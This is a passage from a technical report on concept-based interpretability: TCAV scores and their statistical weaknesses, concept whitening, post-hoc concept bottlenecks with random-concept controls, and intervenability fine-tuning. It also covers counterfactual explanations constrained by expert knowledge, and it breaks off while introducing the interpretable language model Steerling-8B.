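The analyst chooses a layer and collects two sets of pictures, one showing the concept and one picked at random. The pictures can come from outside the network's training data, and the concept doesn't have to be one of its classes. For some concepts, Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures from a search engine. The analyst runs both sets through the network, records the layer's activations and trains a linear classifier to tell the sets apart. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface in the space of activations, and the concept activation vector is perpendicular to it, pointing towards the concept's side.

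A simpler version subtracts the average activations for the random pictures from the average for the concept pictures. Suppose a layer has two units, with averages of (4, 5) for striped pictures and (1, 1) for random ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. A variant called FastCAV instead subtracts the average activations for all the pictures. According to the formulas in *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026), this changes the vector's length but not its direction.

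The analyst then calculates how the score for a class would change if the activations moved slightly along $v$. If $h_k(a)$ is the score that the rest of the network gives class $k$ for activations $a$, the sensitivity for picture $x$ is

$$S(x) = \nabla h_k(a) \cdot v.$$

Suppose the gradients of the zebra score for four zebra pictures are (2, 0), (2, −1), (1, 1) and (1, −2). The sensitivities are then 1.2, 0.4, 1.4 and −1.0. The TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) score is the share of a class's pictures with a positive sensitivity, here 3 out of 4, or 0.75. It ignores how large the sensitivities are. If the layer feeds straight into a linear output, the gradient is the same for every picture, so the score from a single vector can only be 0 or 1.

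### Testing the score against chance

Any two sets of pictures produce a vector, even if the pictures in each have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures each time, and use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. Scores from meaningless vectors should average 0.5 because each vector is as likely to point one way as the other, and reversing it turns a score of 0.8 into 0.2. In one layer of an image classifier, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the test. Of the textures Kim and colleagues compared, "striped" was the most important for zebras wherever the vectors passed.

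The test is weaker than a full randomised control. The concept pictures stay the same in all 500 runs, so any peculiarity they share by accident affects every vector. A fixed set of 50 random pictures, treated as a concept, could therefore pass. With so many runs, even a trivial effect is statistically significant. If the scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average is more than four standard errors from 0.5. A better test would build vectors from many random sets in place of the concept pictures and check whether the real concept's score stands out from theirs.

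### Captions and eye disease

Kim and colleagues tested the method in a case where they knew roughly what evidence the networks used. They wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, then trained four networks, each on data with a different share of captions replaced by random words. To find out what each network relied on, they measured its accuracy on pictures without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network had been using the picture.

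All four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption for cabs. For cucumbers, which they relied on more depended on how reliable the captions had been in training. The TCAV scores for "picture" and "caption" closely followed this pattern. This is good evidence that the method can work, though the test was easy because there were only two possible sources of evidence and they look nothing alike.

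Kim and colleagues also showed 50 people saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction. The participants identified the more important source 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. The comparison somewhat favours TCAV, because Kim and colleagues read the TCAV scores themselves and did not test whether other people would interpret them correctly.

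The TCAV paper's medical example was a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). For grade 4, the concepts that doctors use in diagnosis had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant concept had a low one. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2 had a high score. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, so the high score suggested a plausible cause of these errors. The doctor consulted for the paper said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight for grade 1. TCAV gave her no way to do that, and no experiment tested whether it would fix the errors.

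### Detectable but unused

Schnoor and colleagues distinguish whether a layer encodes a concept from whether the network uses it. The accuracy of the linear classifier measures the first, and the sensitivities are meant to measure the second. Confusing the two can lead to serious mistakes, and the sensitivities can also be misleading.

Suppose one unit in a layer responds to stripes and another to grass, and the network recognises zebras by grass alone, with a zebra score of $3a_2$. If the striped pictures show fabrics, the concept vector is (1, 0). A linear classifier can detect stripes perfectly, but the zebra score's sensitivity to stripes is zero for every picture, so the TCAV score is 0. It would also be 0 if stripes counted strongly against "zebra", because TCAV counts only positive sensitivities.

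Now suppose the striped pictures show zebras standing on grass. The average difference is (1, 1), which gives $v \approx (0.71, 0.71)$. The sensitivity is about 2.1 for every picture and the TCAV score is 1, although the network still ignores stripes. The 500 repetitions would not reveal the problem, because they change only the random pictures and the zebras are always on grass.

Kim and colleagues partly address overlapping concepts with relative vectors. To make one, the analyst trains the classifier to separate a concept from related ones, such as stripes from dots and meshes, instead of from random pictures. This removes what the textures have in common, but it removes grass in the striped pictures only if the dotted and meshed pictures also show grass.

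### Scores that change with the layer and the examples

An analyst has to choose a layer, and the choice can change the result. *GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) calculated TCAV scores in many layers of three standard image classifiers, using 50 pictures per concept. The table shows the average score for "zebra" across layers, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Concept | GoogLeNet | ResNet50V2 | MobileNetV2 |
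|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | 0.78 (0.19) | 0.59 (0.07) | 0.60 (0.15) |
| Zigzagged | 0.65 (0.23) | 0.58 (0.05) | 0.62 (0.10) |
| Dotted | 0.46 (0.22) | 0.47 (0.06) | 0.48 (0.13) |

In one GoogLeNet layer, all three concepts scored highly. An analyst who looked only there might conclude that the network associates zebras with dots.

He and colleagues propose merging the vectors from all layers into one global vector per concept. They compress each layer's vectors to a common size, train a small network to bring vectors for the same concept together, and then combine them. In GoogLeNet, this reduced the standard deviation for "dotted" from 0.22 to 0.02 and for "striped" from 0.19 to 0.04.

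As with attribution penalties, the improvement is less informative than it looks, because the loss used to combine the vectors penalises variation in TCAV scores between layers. Some of that variation may be real, and a global vector could hide it. Kim and colleagues found that texture affected the zebra score in earlier layers, while a concept related to race affected the score for "ping-pong ball" more strongly near the output. Because zebras have no dots, He and colleagues also treat a high score for "dotted" as an error, but this is a judgement of plausibility, and a network may respond to dots anyway. In MobileNetV2, "zigzagged" still scored slightly higher than "striped" after merging (0.63 against 0.60).

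TCAV scores also depend on the examples. He and colleagues used an attack devised by other researchers to alter the "dotted" pictures so that their activations in one layer moved closer to those of striped pictures. The TCAV score of "dotted" for zebras in that layer rose from 0.52 to 0.96, although the network had not changed. With global vectors, the score rose from 0.38 to 0.49. Someone could therefore make a network appear to rely on the right concepts by tampering with the examples alone.

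### Coin flips near zero

Even with good examples, scores for unimportant concepts can be unstable. In practice, the vector for the striped fabrics would not be exactly (1, 0), because one set of pictures would by chance contain slightly more grass than the other. If the vector were (1, 0.01), every zebra picture would have a small positive sensitivity and the TCAV score would be 1, but if it were (1, −0.01), the score would be 0.

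Using more random pictures doesn't solve this. Wenkmann and Garreau, in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), proved that for common versions of the method, the variance of the vector is inversely proportional to the number of random pictures. But they found that the variance of the TCAV score may not fall. With more pictures, the accidental 0.01 shrinks to 0.001, but its sign is still random.

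Schnoor and colleagues replace the yes-or-no count with a gradual one. For each picture, they divide the sensitivity $S$ by its standard error $\tau$, which measures how much $S$ would vary if the analyst collected new examples. They then average

$$\Phi\left(\frac{S}{\tau}\right)$$

over the class, where $\Phi$ converts a number of standard errors into a probability. Under their statistical assumptions, this is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. A sensitivity of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.2 counts as 0.69 instead of 1, and a sensitivity of −0.1 counts as 0.31 instead of 0.

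If the concept has no influence on a picture, the new value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, however many examples the analyst collects. Its variance is 1/12, compared with 1/4 for the yes-or-no count, so the problem is smaller but remains. A more cautious setting divides $S/\tau$ by a constant, which keeps the value closer to 0.5 and reduces the variance further. Schnoor and colleagues prove that this setting can give the same average result as splitting the examples into batches and averaging the batches' scores, with no more variance and only one vector to calculate.

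They tested the methods on ten attributes and ten classes of birds, drawing new examples 250 times for each setting. The cautious version's results varied least. Smoothing hardly changed the concepts' ranking, so its main benefit is a more accurate measure of uncertainty.

An analyst can be very certain about a concept vector that represents the wrong thing, because concepts can be correlated. Some attributes are much more common in certain bird species, so a vector for such an attribute partly points towards those species. When Schnoor and colleagues instead compared birds with and without the attribute within each species and averaged the results, the scores could differ considerably.

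### Concept whitening: similar examples during training

Concept whitening, which Chen, Bei and Rudin introduced in 2020, uses similar sets of examples but changes the network. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe it as removing correlations within a layer and aligning the layer with the concepts. The new layer computes

$$z = Q^{\top} W (a - \mu),$$

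where $\mu$ is the average activation. The matrix $W$ rescales and mixes the activations so that they have equal variance and no correlation with one another, and $Q$ is a rotation. Training chooses $Q$ so that pictures of each concept produce high values on that concept's own axis, while the other weights continue to learn the task.

Whitening makes the concepts easier to separate. In an ordinary layer, the vectors for related concepts such as brown hair and black hair often point in similar directions, so moving along one also moves along the other. After whitening, the axes are at right angles and the values along them are uncorrelated over the training data.

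But real concepts are often correlated. If stripes and grass usually occur together, two uncorrelated axes can't both track their concepts perfectly. An axis can also carry information beyond its concept, as a unit in a concept bottleneck can. Like interchange training, whitening produces a different network, so it can't explain one already in use.

### Post-hoc concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck trained with labels needs concept labels for the training examples. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid this by keeping most of a finished network and replacing its final classifier. They first collect a vector $v_j$ for each concept. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) lists several ways to do so, including differences of averages, linear classifiers, and statistical methods that find directions first and leave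 people to name them afterwards. The concept scores and the new answer are

$$\hat{c}_j = v_j \cdot a, \qquad \hat{y} = \text{softmax}(W\hat{c} + b),$$

where softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Only $W$ and $b$ need training on the task. If they are sparse, a person can read the reasons for an answer from a few weights.

The concept examples can come from another dataset. If no examples are available, a model that matches images with text can derive the concept directions from the concepts' names. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that the new models matched the accuracy of the original networks. In their user study, people edited the models by giving feedback on concepts, which substantially improved performance without retraining or data from the new setting.

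These explanations describe the new classifier, not the network it replaced. If the original network recognised zebras by the grass around them and "grass" is not on the list of concepts, the new classifier may well use stripes instead. The explanation "zebra, because of the stripes" would then be true only of the new classifier, even if it and the original network gave the same answer for every picture.

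A common variant preserves accuracy by giving the classifier the original activations $a$ alongside the concept scores. But the scores are calculated from $a$, so the classifier can predict without using them. Like a side channel in an ordinary bottleneck, access to $a$ improves accuracy but weakens the explanation.

### Random concepts work nearly as well

As a control, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the concept vectors with random ones and trained only the final classifier. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose with the number of random vectors and approached that of the network without a bottleneck. Models with real concepts did only marginally better than models with the same number of random ones. Results on three other datasets were similar.

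A small example shows why. Suppose a layer has two units and the original score for "zebra" is $2a_1 + a_2$. Someone chooses two arbitrary directions and names the results "stripes" and "hooves":

$$c_1 = a_1 + 2a_2, \qquad c_2 = 3a_1 - a_2.$$

These equations can be solved for the activations, which gives $a_1 = (c_1 + 2c_2)/7$ and $a_2 = (3c_1 - c_2)/7$. Substituting them into the original score gives

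$$2a_1 + a_2 = \frac{5c_1 + 3c_2}{7}.$$

A classifier with weights of 5/7 for "stripes" and 3/7 for "hooves" therefore reproduces the original score exactly. A reader would think the zebra score depends mostly on stripes and somewhat on hooves, but the concept names are arbitrary.

Large layers often need far fewer random concepts than they have units. Suppose the activations of $d$ units all lie in a flat subspace with only $m$ dimensions, so that $a = Uz$, where $z$ has $m$ entries. A random matrix $P$ with at least $m$ rows produces the concept scores $c = Pa = PUz$. The matrix $PU$ almost certainly has full rank, so a linear classifier can recover the activations as

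$$a = U(PU)^{\dagger}c,$$

where $\dagger$ marks the pseudoinverse, and then apply the original weights. With 2,000 units but only 50 dimensions, 50 random concepts would be enough.

There is evidence that real activations lie near a curved surface with few dimensions, rather than exactly in a flat subspace. Schmalwasser and colleagues cite a theorem that the number of random directions needed to preserve distances on such a surface grows in proportion to its number of dimensions but only slowly with the number of units. In their experiments, a linear decoder reconstructed the activations more accurately as the number of random concepts grew, which supports this account.

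The result shows that good accuracy is no evidence that real concept scores are meaningful, although they may still be. Likewise, pathway networks with shuffled genes were accurate, so accuracy did not validate the pathways. Random concepts would probably perform worse under a strict limit on the number of concepts per class, because the reconstruction generally needs all the scores.

### Two causes of invalid concepts

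Schmalwasser and colleagues then examined the concept scores directly. They call the scores faithful if they predict the true concepts as well as possible on the pictures used for the task (concept validity, in this report's terms). They identify two ways in which scores can fail to be faithful.

The examples may look different from the pictures in the task. A vector for "striped" learned from close-ups of fabric may not work on distant birds, even though "striped" means the same in both. To estimate this risk, Schmalwasser and colleagues train a classifier to tell the two sets of pictures apart from their activations. If its error rate is $\varepsilon$, the estimated distance between the sets is

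$$\hat{d} = 2(1 - 2\varepsilon).$$

The distance is 0 if the classifier is only guessing and 2 if it never makes a mistake. On an artificial dataset, the distance had a correlation above 0.9 with the loss of concept accuracy between one set of pictures and another. The measure is practical because it needs no concept labels for the task. A large distance suggests that the concept may fail on the new pictures but doesn't prove it, because the two sets may differ in ways that don't affect the concept.

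The other cause is systematic error in labels from a program. Let $\tilde{c}(x)$ be the program's label, $c(x)$ the true one and $f(x)$ the activations. For standard linear models, training on the program's labels leads to the same concept scores as training on the true ones if the errors are unrelated to the activations:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde{c}(x) - c(x))\, f(x)\big] = 0.$$

Errors unrelated to the activations tend to cancel out. But if a program reports a boat whenever it detects water, its errors occur in pictures where the units for water are active. These errors don't average to zero, so the "boat" score becomes partly a score for water.

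They measured both problems on Elements, an artificial dataset from *Explaining Explainability* (2024) by Nicolson and colleagues. Each picture in the task showed one object with a shape, a colour and a texture, and there were 36 classes. The last two columns compare a classifier trained on the concept scores with a fixed one that applies the correct rule for deriving classes from true concepts.

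| Source of the concept scores | Concepts right | Classes right, trained classifier | Classes right, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures from the task, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Very different pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task pictures, 25% of labels flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
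| Task pictures, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task pictures, labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Task pictures, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

CLIP and DINOv3 supply labels by comparing pictures with text, and Grounding DINO detects objects described in text. The trained classifier was almost perfect in every case. With the correct rule, accuracy fell as low as 4 per cent, compared with the 3 per cent expected from guessing. The concept scores from very different pictures were 98 per cent accurate on pictures of their own kind, so testing them only on those pictures would not have revealed the problem.

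Concept accuracy can also be misleading. Grounding DINO's labels led to 85 per cent accuracy on the concepts but made the correct rule almost useless. Schmalwasser and colleagues observe that the detector was poor at finding concepts in these artificial pictures. Each object has only one shape, one colour and one texture, so most concepts are absent from any picture, and a model that nearly always answers "absent" will usually be right. The reverse happened with pictures of several objects that all had the concept, presumably because the scores were uniformly too high or too low. That would change many yes-or-no answers but not which colour or shape scored highest.

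The row with flipped labels supports the claim that random errors do little harm, though for a slightly different reason from the one given. Flipping a quarter of the yes-or-no labels creates errors that are technically related to the activations, because a present concept can only be mislabeled "no" and an absent one only "yes". The flips move the ideal scores from 1 and 0 to 0.75 and 0.25, which are still on the correct side of 0.5.

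Schmalwasser and colleagues also suggest ranking labelling programs by the average correlation between their errors and the activations. The correlation was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, which ranks Grounding DINO best and exactly reverses their order under the correct rule. The differences are tiny, and the models also differed in other ways, but the measure does not seem ready to guide the choice of a labelling program. Checking a few hundred labels by hand, with present and absent concepts counted separately, would probably be more reliable.

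### Making a black box respond to corrections

Laguna and colleagues found a way for people to correct concepts in an ordinary finished network, without a bottleneck, using a small set of examples with concept labels. They train a linear probe $q$ to predict the concepts from the activations $z$ of one layer. When a doctor supplies the correct concepts $c'$, a program looks for new activations $z'$ that agree with them according to the probe but stay close to the old ones, by minimising

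$$\lambda L_c\big(q(z'), c'\big) + \lVert z - z' \rVert.$$

The remaining layers then compute a new answer from $z'$. Here the program constructs the activations, whereas an interchange intervention takes them from another real input.

Laguna and colleagues call the average reduction in error after such corrections the model's intervenability, and they fine-tune networks to increase it. In their main version, they keep the layers up to $z$ fixed and train the later layers to give the right answer from corrected activations.

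Laguna and colleagues compared original and fine-tuned networks with bottlenecks trained jointly on concepts and answers, and with post-hoc bottlenecks. In artificial data where the listed concepts fully determined the answer, corrections helped the jointly trained bottleneck much more than the original network, and fine-tuning nearly closed the gap. When the list was incomplete, the original and fine-tuned networks were more accurate than the jointly trained bottleneck, and correcting a post-hoc bottleneck made its predictions worse. They suspect that leakage caused this. Also passing the original activations to the classifier did not solve the problem.

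Corrections worked well for every type of model on an easy set of animal photographs. A more realistic test was to decide whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormal finding, using 13 other labels from radiologists' reports as the concepts. The AUCs in the table are from before any corrections.

| Model | AUC, concepts | AUC, diagnosis | Effect of corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.743 | 0.789 | None |
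| Trained bottleneck | 0.744 | 0.765 | Helped |
| Post-hoc bottleneck | 0.707 | 0.801 | Slight, none or harmful |
| Fine-tuned network | 0.744 | 0.808 | Helped most |

The concepts were detectable in the original network but apparently unused. A linear probe could predict the findings from the network's activations about as well as the trained bottleneck could, but changing the activations to match the correct findings did not improve the diagnosis. This is not conclusive, because the network may have used the findings in a form that a linear probe misses. The failure of the post-hoc bottleneck is more surprising, because the correct findings should largely determine whether an X-ray is abnormal.

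Even before any corrections, the fine-tuned network was slightly more accurate than the original. Two other ways of fine-tuning on the same data gave AUCs of 0.785 and 0.773, so the additional data alone do not explain the improvement. In the artificial data, fine-tuning still worked with only 0.5 per cent of the original labelled examples, while post-hoc bottlenecks responded much less well to corrections when labels were scarce.

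On this evidence, fine-tuning therefore looks like a better choice than a post-hoc bottleneck for a clinic that mainly wants a model its doctors can correct. However, Laguna and colleagues simulated the corrections with true labels, so real doctors' mistakes could reduce the benefit. The fine-tuned network also does not explain its uncorrected diagnoses. Its later layers have learned to respond when a program moves the activations along the probe's directions, but they could still base ordinary diagnoses on something else, such as differences between X-ray machines.

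## After training: counterfactual explanations that respect expert knowledge

People who receive an unwelcome decision often want to know what would have changed it. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to their own case that would have done so, for example "you would have received the loan if your income had been $10,000 higher". It changes only the input, whereas an interchange intervention changes activations inside the network.

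In 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed what became the standard way to find one. For a model $f$, an input $x$ and a desired decision $y'$, a program searches for the altered input $c$ that minimises

$$L\big(f(c), y'\big) + |x - c|.$$

The first term pushes $c$ towards the desired decision, and the second keeps it close to $x$. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, point out that such explanations are always true of the model, because the new decision is the model's own output for $c$. This faithfulness is narrow, since it covers one altered input and does not show how the model reached either decision. Whether the change is the smallest one also depends on how the program measures distance.

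The nearest counterfactual, the smallest change to the input that would alter a model's output, can be accurate but useless. If a lender's model favours younger applicants, for example, the smallest change that secures a loan may be for the applicant to become three years younger. Domain knowledge can exclude such impossible changes. Researchers describe the remaining counterfactuals as feasible or sometimes plausible, where "plausible" means that the change is realistic, not that the explanation matches what a person expects.

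### Fixed features and permitted ranges

Mothilal and colleagues' program DiCE generates several counterfactuals at once and favors sets whose members differ from each other, so that the user has a choice. The user can also specify which features may change and set a range for each, such as an income of no more than $200,000. Fixing race and setting the minimum age to the applicant's current age prevents DiCE from suggesting that the applicant change race or become younger.

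Ranges for single features can't express how features relate to each other. When Mothilal and colleagues explained a model that predicts income from census data, nearly 80 per cent of the counterfactuals changed the person's education. More than a third of those were infeasible, mostly because they added a degree without adding any years to the person's age. The researchers removed the infeasible ones afterwards with a filter.

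### Causal relations between features

Mahajan, Tan and Sharma (2019), in *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers*, argue that a counterfactual can resemble real data and still be infeasible, because feasibility depends on causal constraints. For example, a counterfactual that gives a 30-year-old a master's degree without changing their age looks realistic, since many 30-year-olds have one, but nobody can earn a degree without getting older.

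They therefore change the distance. If feature $v$ has known causes $p_1, \dots, p_k$, the program compares its new value with the value those causes would now produce, instead of with the old value:

$$\text{Dist}\big(c_v,\ g(c_{p_1}, \dots, c_{p_k})\big).$$

Suppose people typically save 20 per cent of their income, and an applicant earns $2,000 a month and saves $400. If a counterfactual raises the income to $3,000, the expected savings are $600. Raising savings to $600 adds $200 to the ordinary distance but nothing to the causal distance. Leaving savings at $400 adds $200 to the causal distance.

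The formula has a weakness: it ignores the person's original value. An unusually thrifty applicant who saves $700 on an income of $2,000 would receive a penalty of 300 even if they changed nothing, so the method pulls unusual people towards the average.

The exact function $g$ is rarely known, so Mahajan and colleagues also used simple rules: age can't fall, and more education requires a higher age. They tested these on census data selected so that younger people tended to have higher incomes. A method that only keeps counterfactuals similar to the training data satisfied the rules about 40 per cent of the time, and methods that used the rules did better. When nobody can write down a rule, people could label counterfactuals as feasible or not. With 100 labels, nearly 80 per cent of new counterfactuals satisfied the age rule, although the labels apparently came from the rule itself, not from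 people.

### Features the user already knows

A feasible explanation may still mean nothing to the person who receives it. Jeyasothy, Laugel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Prior Knowledge in Post-hoc Explanations*, add a penalty for changing features outside the set $E$ that the user knows. Among all inputs $e$ that receive a different decision from $x$, their method looks for the one that minimises

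$$\lVert x - e \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i \notin E} (x_i - e_i)^2.$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this gives the nearest counterfactual. With a very large $\lambda$ it avoids unfamiliar features wherever it can.

Suppose a model predicts a low risk of diabetes if a certain blood marker is within its limit, or if weight and exercise are both within theirs. A patient is one unit outside each limit and has never heard of the marker. Option A changes the marker by 1, a squared distance of 1. Option B changes weight and exercise by 1 each, a squared distance of $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$. The costs are

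$$\text{cost}(A) = 1 + \lambda, \qquad \text{cost}(B) = 2.$$

The method chooses A if $\lambda$ is below 1 and B if it is above 1. Both describe the model accurately, since either change would lead it to predict low risk. But B is not the smallest change, and a patient who sees only B won't learn that the model responds to the marker.

Jeyasothy and colleagues tested the method on one artificial and two real datasets. They had no users, so they trained a small decision tree on each dataset and treated the features it used as the familiar ones. The table gives average squared distances, with the part due to unfamiliar features in brackets.

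| Dataset | Nearest counterfactual | With the penalty | Familiar features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons (artificial) | 0.32 (0.14) | 0.42 (0.08) | 1.48 (0) |
| Boston house prices | 1.48 (0.70) | 1.72 (0.13) | 2.26 (0) |
| Breast cancer | 8.82 (7.27) | 10.74 (1.25) | 22.42 (0) |

On the breast cancer data, the penalty increased the total distance by 22 per cent but reduced the part from unfamiliar features by 83 per cent. Using only familiar features more than doubled the distance. It also produced no counterfactual in 11 per cent of the breast cancer cases and 20 per cent of the half-moons cases, which the table leaves out.

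The compromise looks attractive, but Jeyasothy and colleagues picked a $\lambda$ for each dataset that gave interesting results, so the figures illustrate what is possible and not what to expect. (They state $\lambda = 1$ for the house prices, but the costs they report fit $\lambda = 3$.)

### Advice for a patient, evidence for an auditor

Option B suits a patient who wants to know what to do, if the patient can change the familiar features. Some familiar features, such as age, can't be changed, so the method still needs a list of fixed features. Losing weight may lower the patient's predicted risk, but whether it would lower the real risk is a separate medical question.

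An auditor needs to know which features influence a model's decisions, including features that nobody can change. Mothilal and colleagues give an example from a model that predicts whether people awaiting trial will reoffend. Changing only one African-American woman's race to Caucasian reversed her prediction. She cannot use this counterfactual as advice, but an auditor checking for racial bias needs to see it. If the designer had not allowed race to vary, the counterfactuals would still have been true, but they would not have shown that race affected her prediction.

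Constraints on counterfactuals can also hide proxies, which are features that carry information about a sensitive one. Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness setting*, studied models trained without sensitive features. They generated counterfactuals for people the model had rejected and used the changes to find proxies. This approach could miss a proxy for race if a penalty on unfamiliar features kept an applicant's neighbourhood code out of the counterfactuals. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes an audit that deliberately changes protected features and their proxies instead of holding them constant.

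For a linear classifier, the nearest counterfactual changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so a single counterfactual reveals all the relative weights. *XAudit* (2022), a theoretical study of auditing, accordingly finds counterfactuals extremely helpful for testing whether such a classifier is sensitive to a feature. The penalty of Jeyasothy and colleagues distorts this information by dividing the changes in unfamiliar features by $1 + \lambda$ relative to the others. With $\lambda = 4$, a familiar feature would change five times as much as an unfamiliar one of equal weight. An auditor who knows $\lambda$ and $E$ can correct for this and recover the weights, unless the method excludes unfamiliar features altogether.

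Jeyasothy and colleagues also describe, but did not test, a version with the opposite aim, adding to what the user knows. The penalty then applies to familiar features. In the diabetes example, A would score 1 and B would score $2 + 2\lambda$, so the method, which picks the lower score, would always choose A. That would suit a doctor who already knows that weight and exercise matter. For many purposes it would be simplest to show both options and say which is the smaller change.

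### Evaluations with the designers' own rules

In *FCx*, Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026) compared a new method with ten others. Like Mahajan and colleagues, they penalise rule violations while training a network to generate counterfactuals. The table shows the percentage of counterfactuals that obeyed a rule about two features, which were age and education in every dataset except the law school one.

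| Dataset | DiCE | Mahajan and colleagues | FCx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census) | 11.5 | 70.4 | 82.9 |
| KDD Census | 88.4 | 74.4 | 90.8 |
| Law school | 24.2 | 75.5 | 94.6 |
| Folktables (census) | 10.0 | 68.0 | 84.3 |

FCx guarantees that features such as race stay fixed, because it copies them from the original. It uses a penalty for the rule about age and education, and a penalty can't guarantee that the rule is obeyed, although Markou and colleagues say that FCx guarantees feasibility. The comparison with DiCE also seems unfair. Only 8 per cent of DiCE's counterfactuals on Folktables obeyed the simpler rule that age must not fall, but setting a permitted range for age would have enforced that rule.

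Hard rules guarantee that counterfactuals respect them, but they leave many people without an explanation. Iakovets, Samarathunga and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, sought counterfactuals for the income predictions of 1,000 people under rules that fix age and sex, allow education to move by one level, and limit changes in occupation and working hours. PACE found a counterfactual for 24 per cent of them. DiCE found one for 74 per cent, but only 4 per cent of its counterfactuals obeyed the rules. In a smaller test, random search among the permitted changes succeeded as often as PACE, so the benefit came from the rules, not the logic program that applied them. Systematic search outperformed random search only when looser rules permitted many more changes.

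All of PACE's counterfactuals are feasible by its own rules, but these rules let people gain or lose a degree without a change in age. Every PACE counterfactual that changes education is infeasible under the rule of Mahajan and colleagues.

None of these studies included a randomised control with arbitrary rules of the same form. The result on the main measure, rule compliance, is predictable because a method that strictly enforces arbitrary rules also obeys them 100 per cent of the time. Iakovets and colleagues used one outside measure, the average distance from a counterfactual to the five most similar people in the training data. It was 0.354 with the rules and 0.944 with an unconstrained search. This is better evidence, but the rules permit only small steps, and arbitrary rules with equally small steps might do as well.

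In *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints*, Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa (2025) ran a much larger comparison, on 140 datasets. Their method, DANCE, accepts relations between features from experts or learns them from data. It did significantly better than the other methods on feasibility, but its counterfactuals were significantly less diverse than DiCE's, probably because strong relations leave fewer ways to change an input. The result is limited because DANCE minimises the same measure of feasibility that the comparison used, and because all the relations in the benchmark came from an algorithm, since 140 datasets were too many for experts. Bobek and colleagues also warn against treating the learned relations as causal.

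### Explanations in the user's words

Knowledge about the user can also make an explanation more complete. Bensalem, Djelil and colleagues (2026), in *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge*, let users divide each feature into ranges with names such as "low" and "medium". Describing a counterfactual with these names hides any change within a single range. For a model that predicts flight delays, 69 per cent of DiCE's counterfactuals contained both visible and hidden changes. Bensalem and colleagues consider these potentially deceptive, because users would not know everything that has to change.

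Their variant of DiCE measures distance in terms of the named ranges and is designed so that all its changes are visible. Its explanations also differ considerably from those the original DiCE gives for the same model. On average, only 38 per cent of the features changed by either method were changed by both. At that rate, two explanations that each changed five features, the typical number, would share fewer than three.

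### What people choose

Standard measures of counterfactuals are a poor guide to what people think of them. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactuals and compared the ratings with seven measures, including distance and the number of changed features. The correlations were mostly weak and varied between datasets, and combining the measures did not reliably help. The study was large enough to detect only strong correlations within each dataset, and none of the measures assessed whether a counterfactual obeys expert rules.

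Designers can also be wrong about what users find easy. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, showed 20 people pairs of changes that would get an imaginary loan approved. In each pair, one change was smaller by unweighted distance, and the other was smaller after the researchers weighted each feature by how hard they thought it was to change. People chose the second only 36 per cent of the time, so the researchers' weights matched people's choices less well than no weights at all.

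In a second study, Choudhury and colleagues used the earlier choices of 41 people to learn separate weights for each person. When offered the option their own weights favoured and the nearest one, they preferred the former 80 per cent of the time. Many also had firm limits. One person would not consider any change that required a credit score above 780, because reaching that score would take years of punctual payments. Users could state such limits themselves, and a program like DiCE could apply them as permitted ranges.

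## All three stages in one language model: Steerling-8B

A developer that trains its own model can use domain knowledge at every stage. The AI company Guide Labs did this with Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters that it released in February 2026. One layer expresses the model's hidden state in terms of named concepts, labels for those concepts guide the training, and users of the finished model can turn individual concepts up or down. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced the model as the first inherently interpretable language model, and Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a technical report from June, explains how it works.

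### Dividing the hidden state

A language model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. Steerling-8B doesn't write strictly from left to right. It fills in hidden tokens in any order within blocks of 64. For each token, 32 layers produce a hidden state $h$, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model passes $h$ straight to its output layer, but Steerling-8B first divides it into three parts:

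$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat{k} = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat{u} = \sum_j u_j U_j.$$

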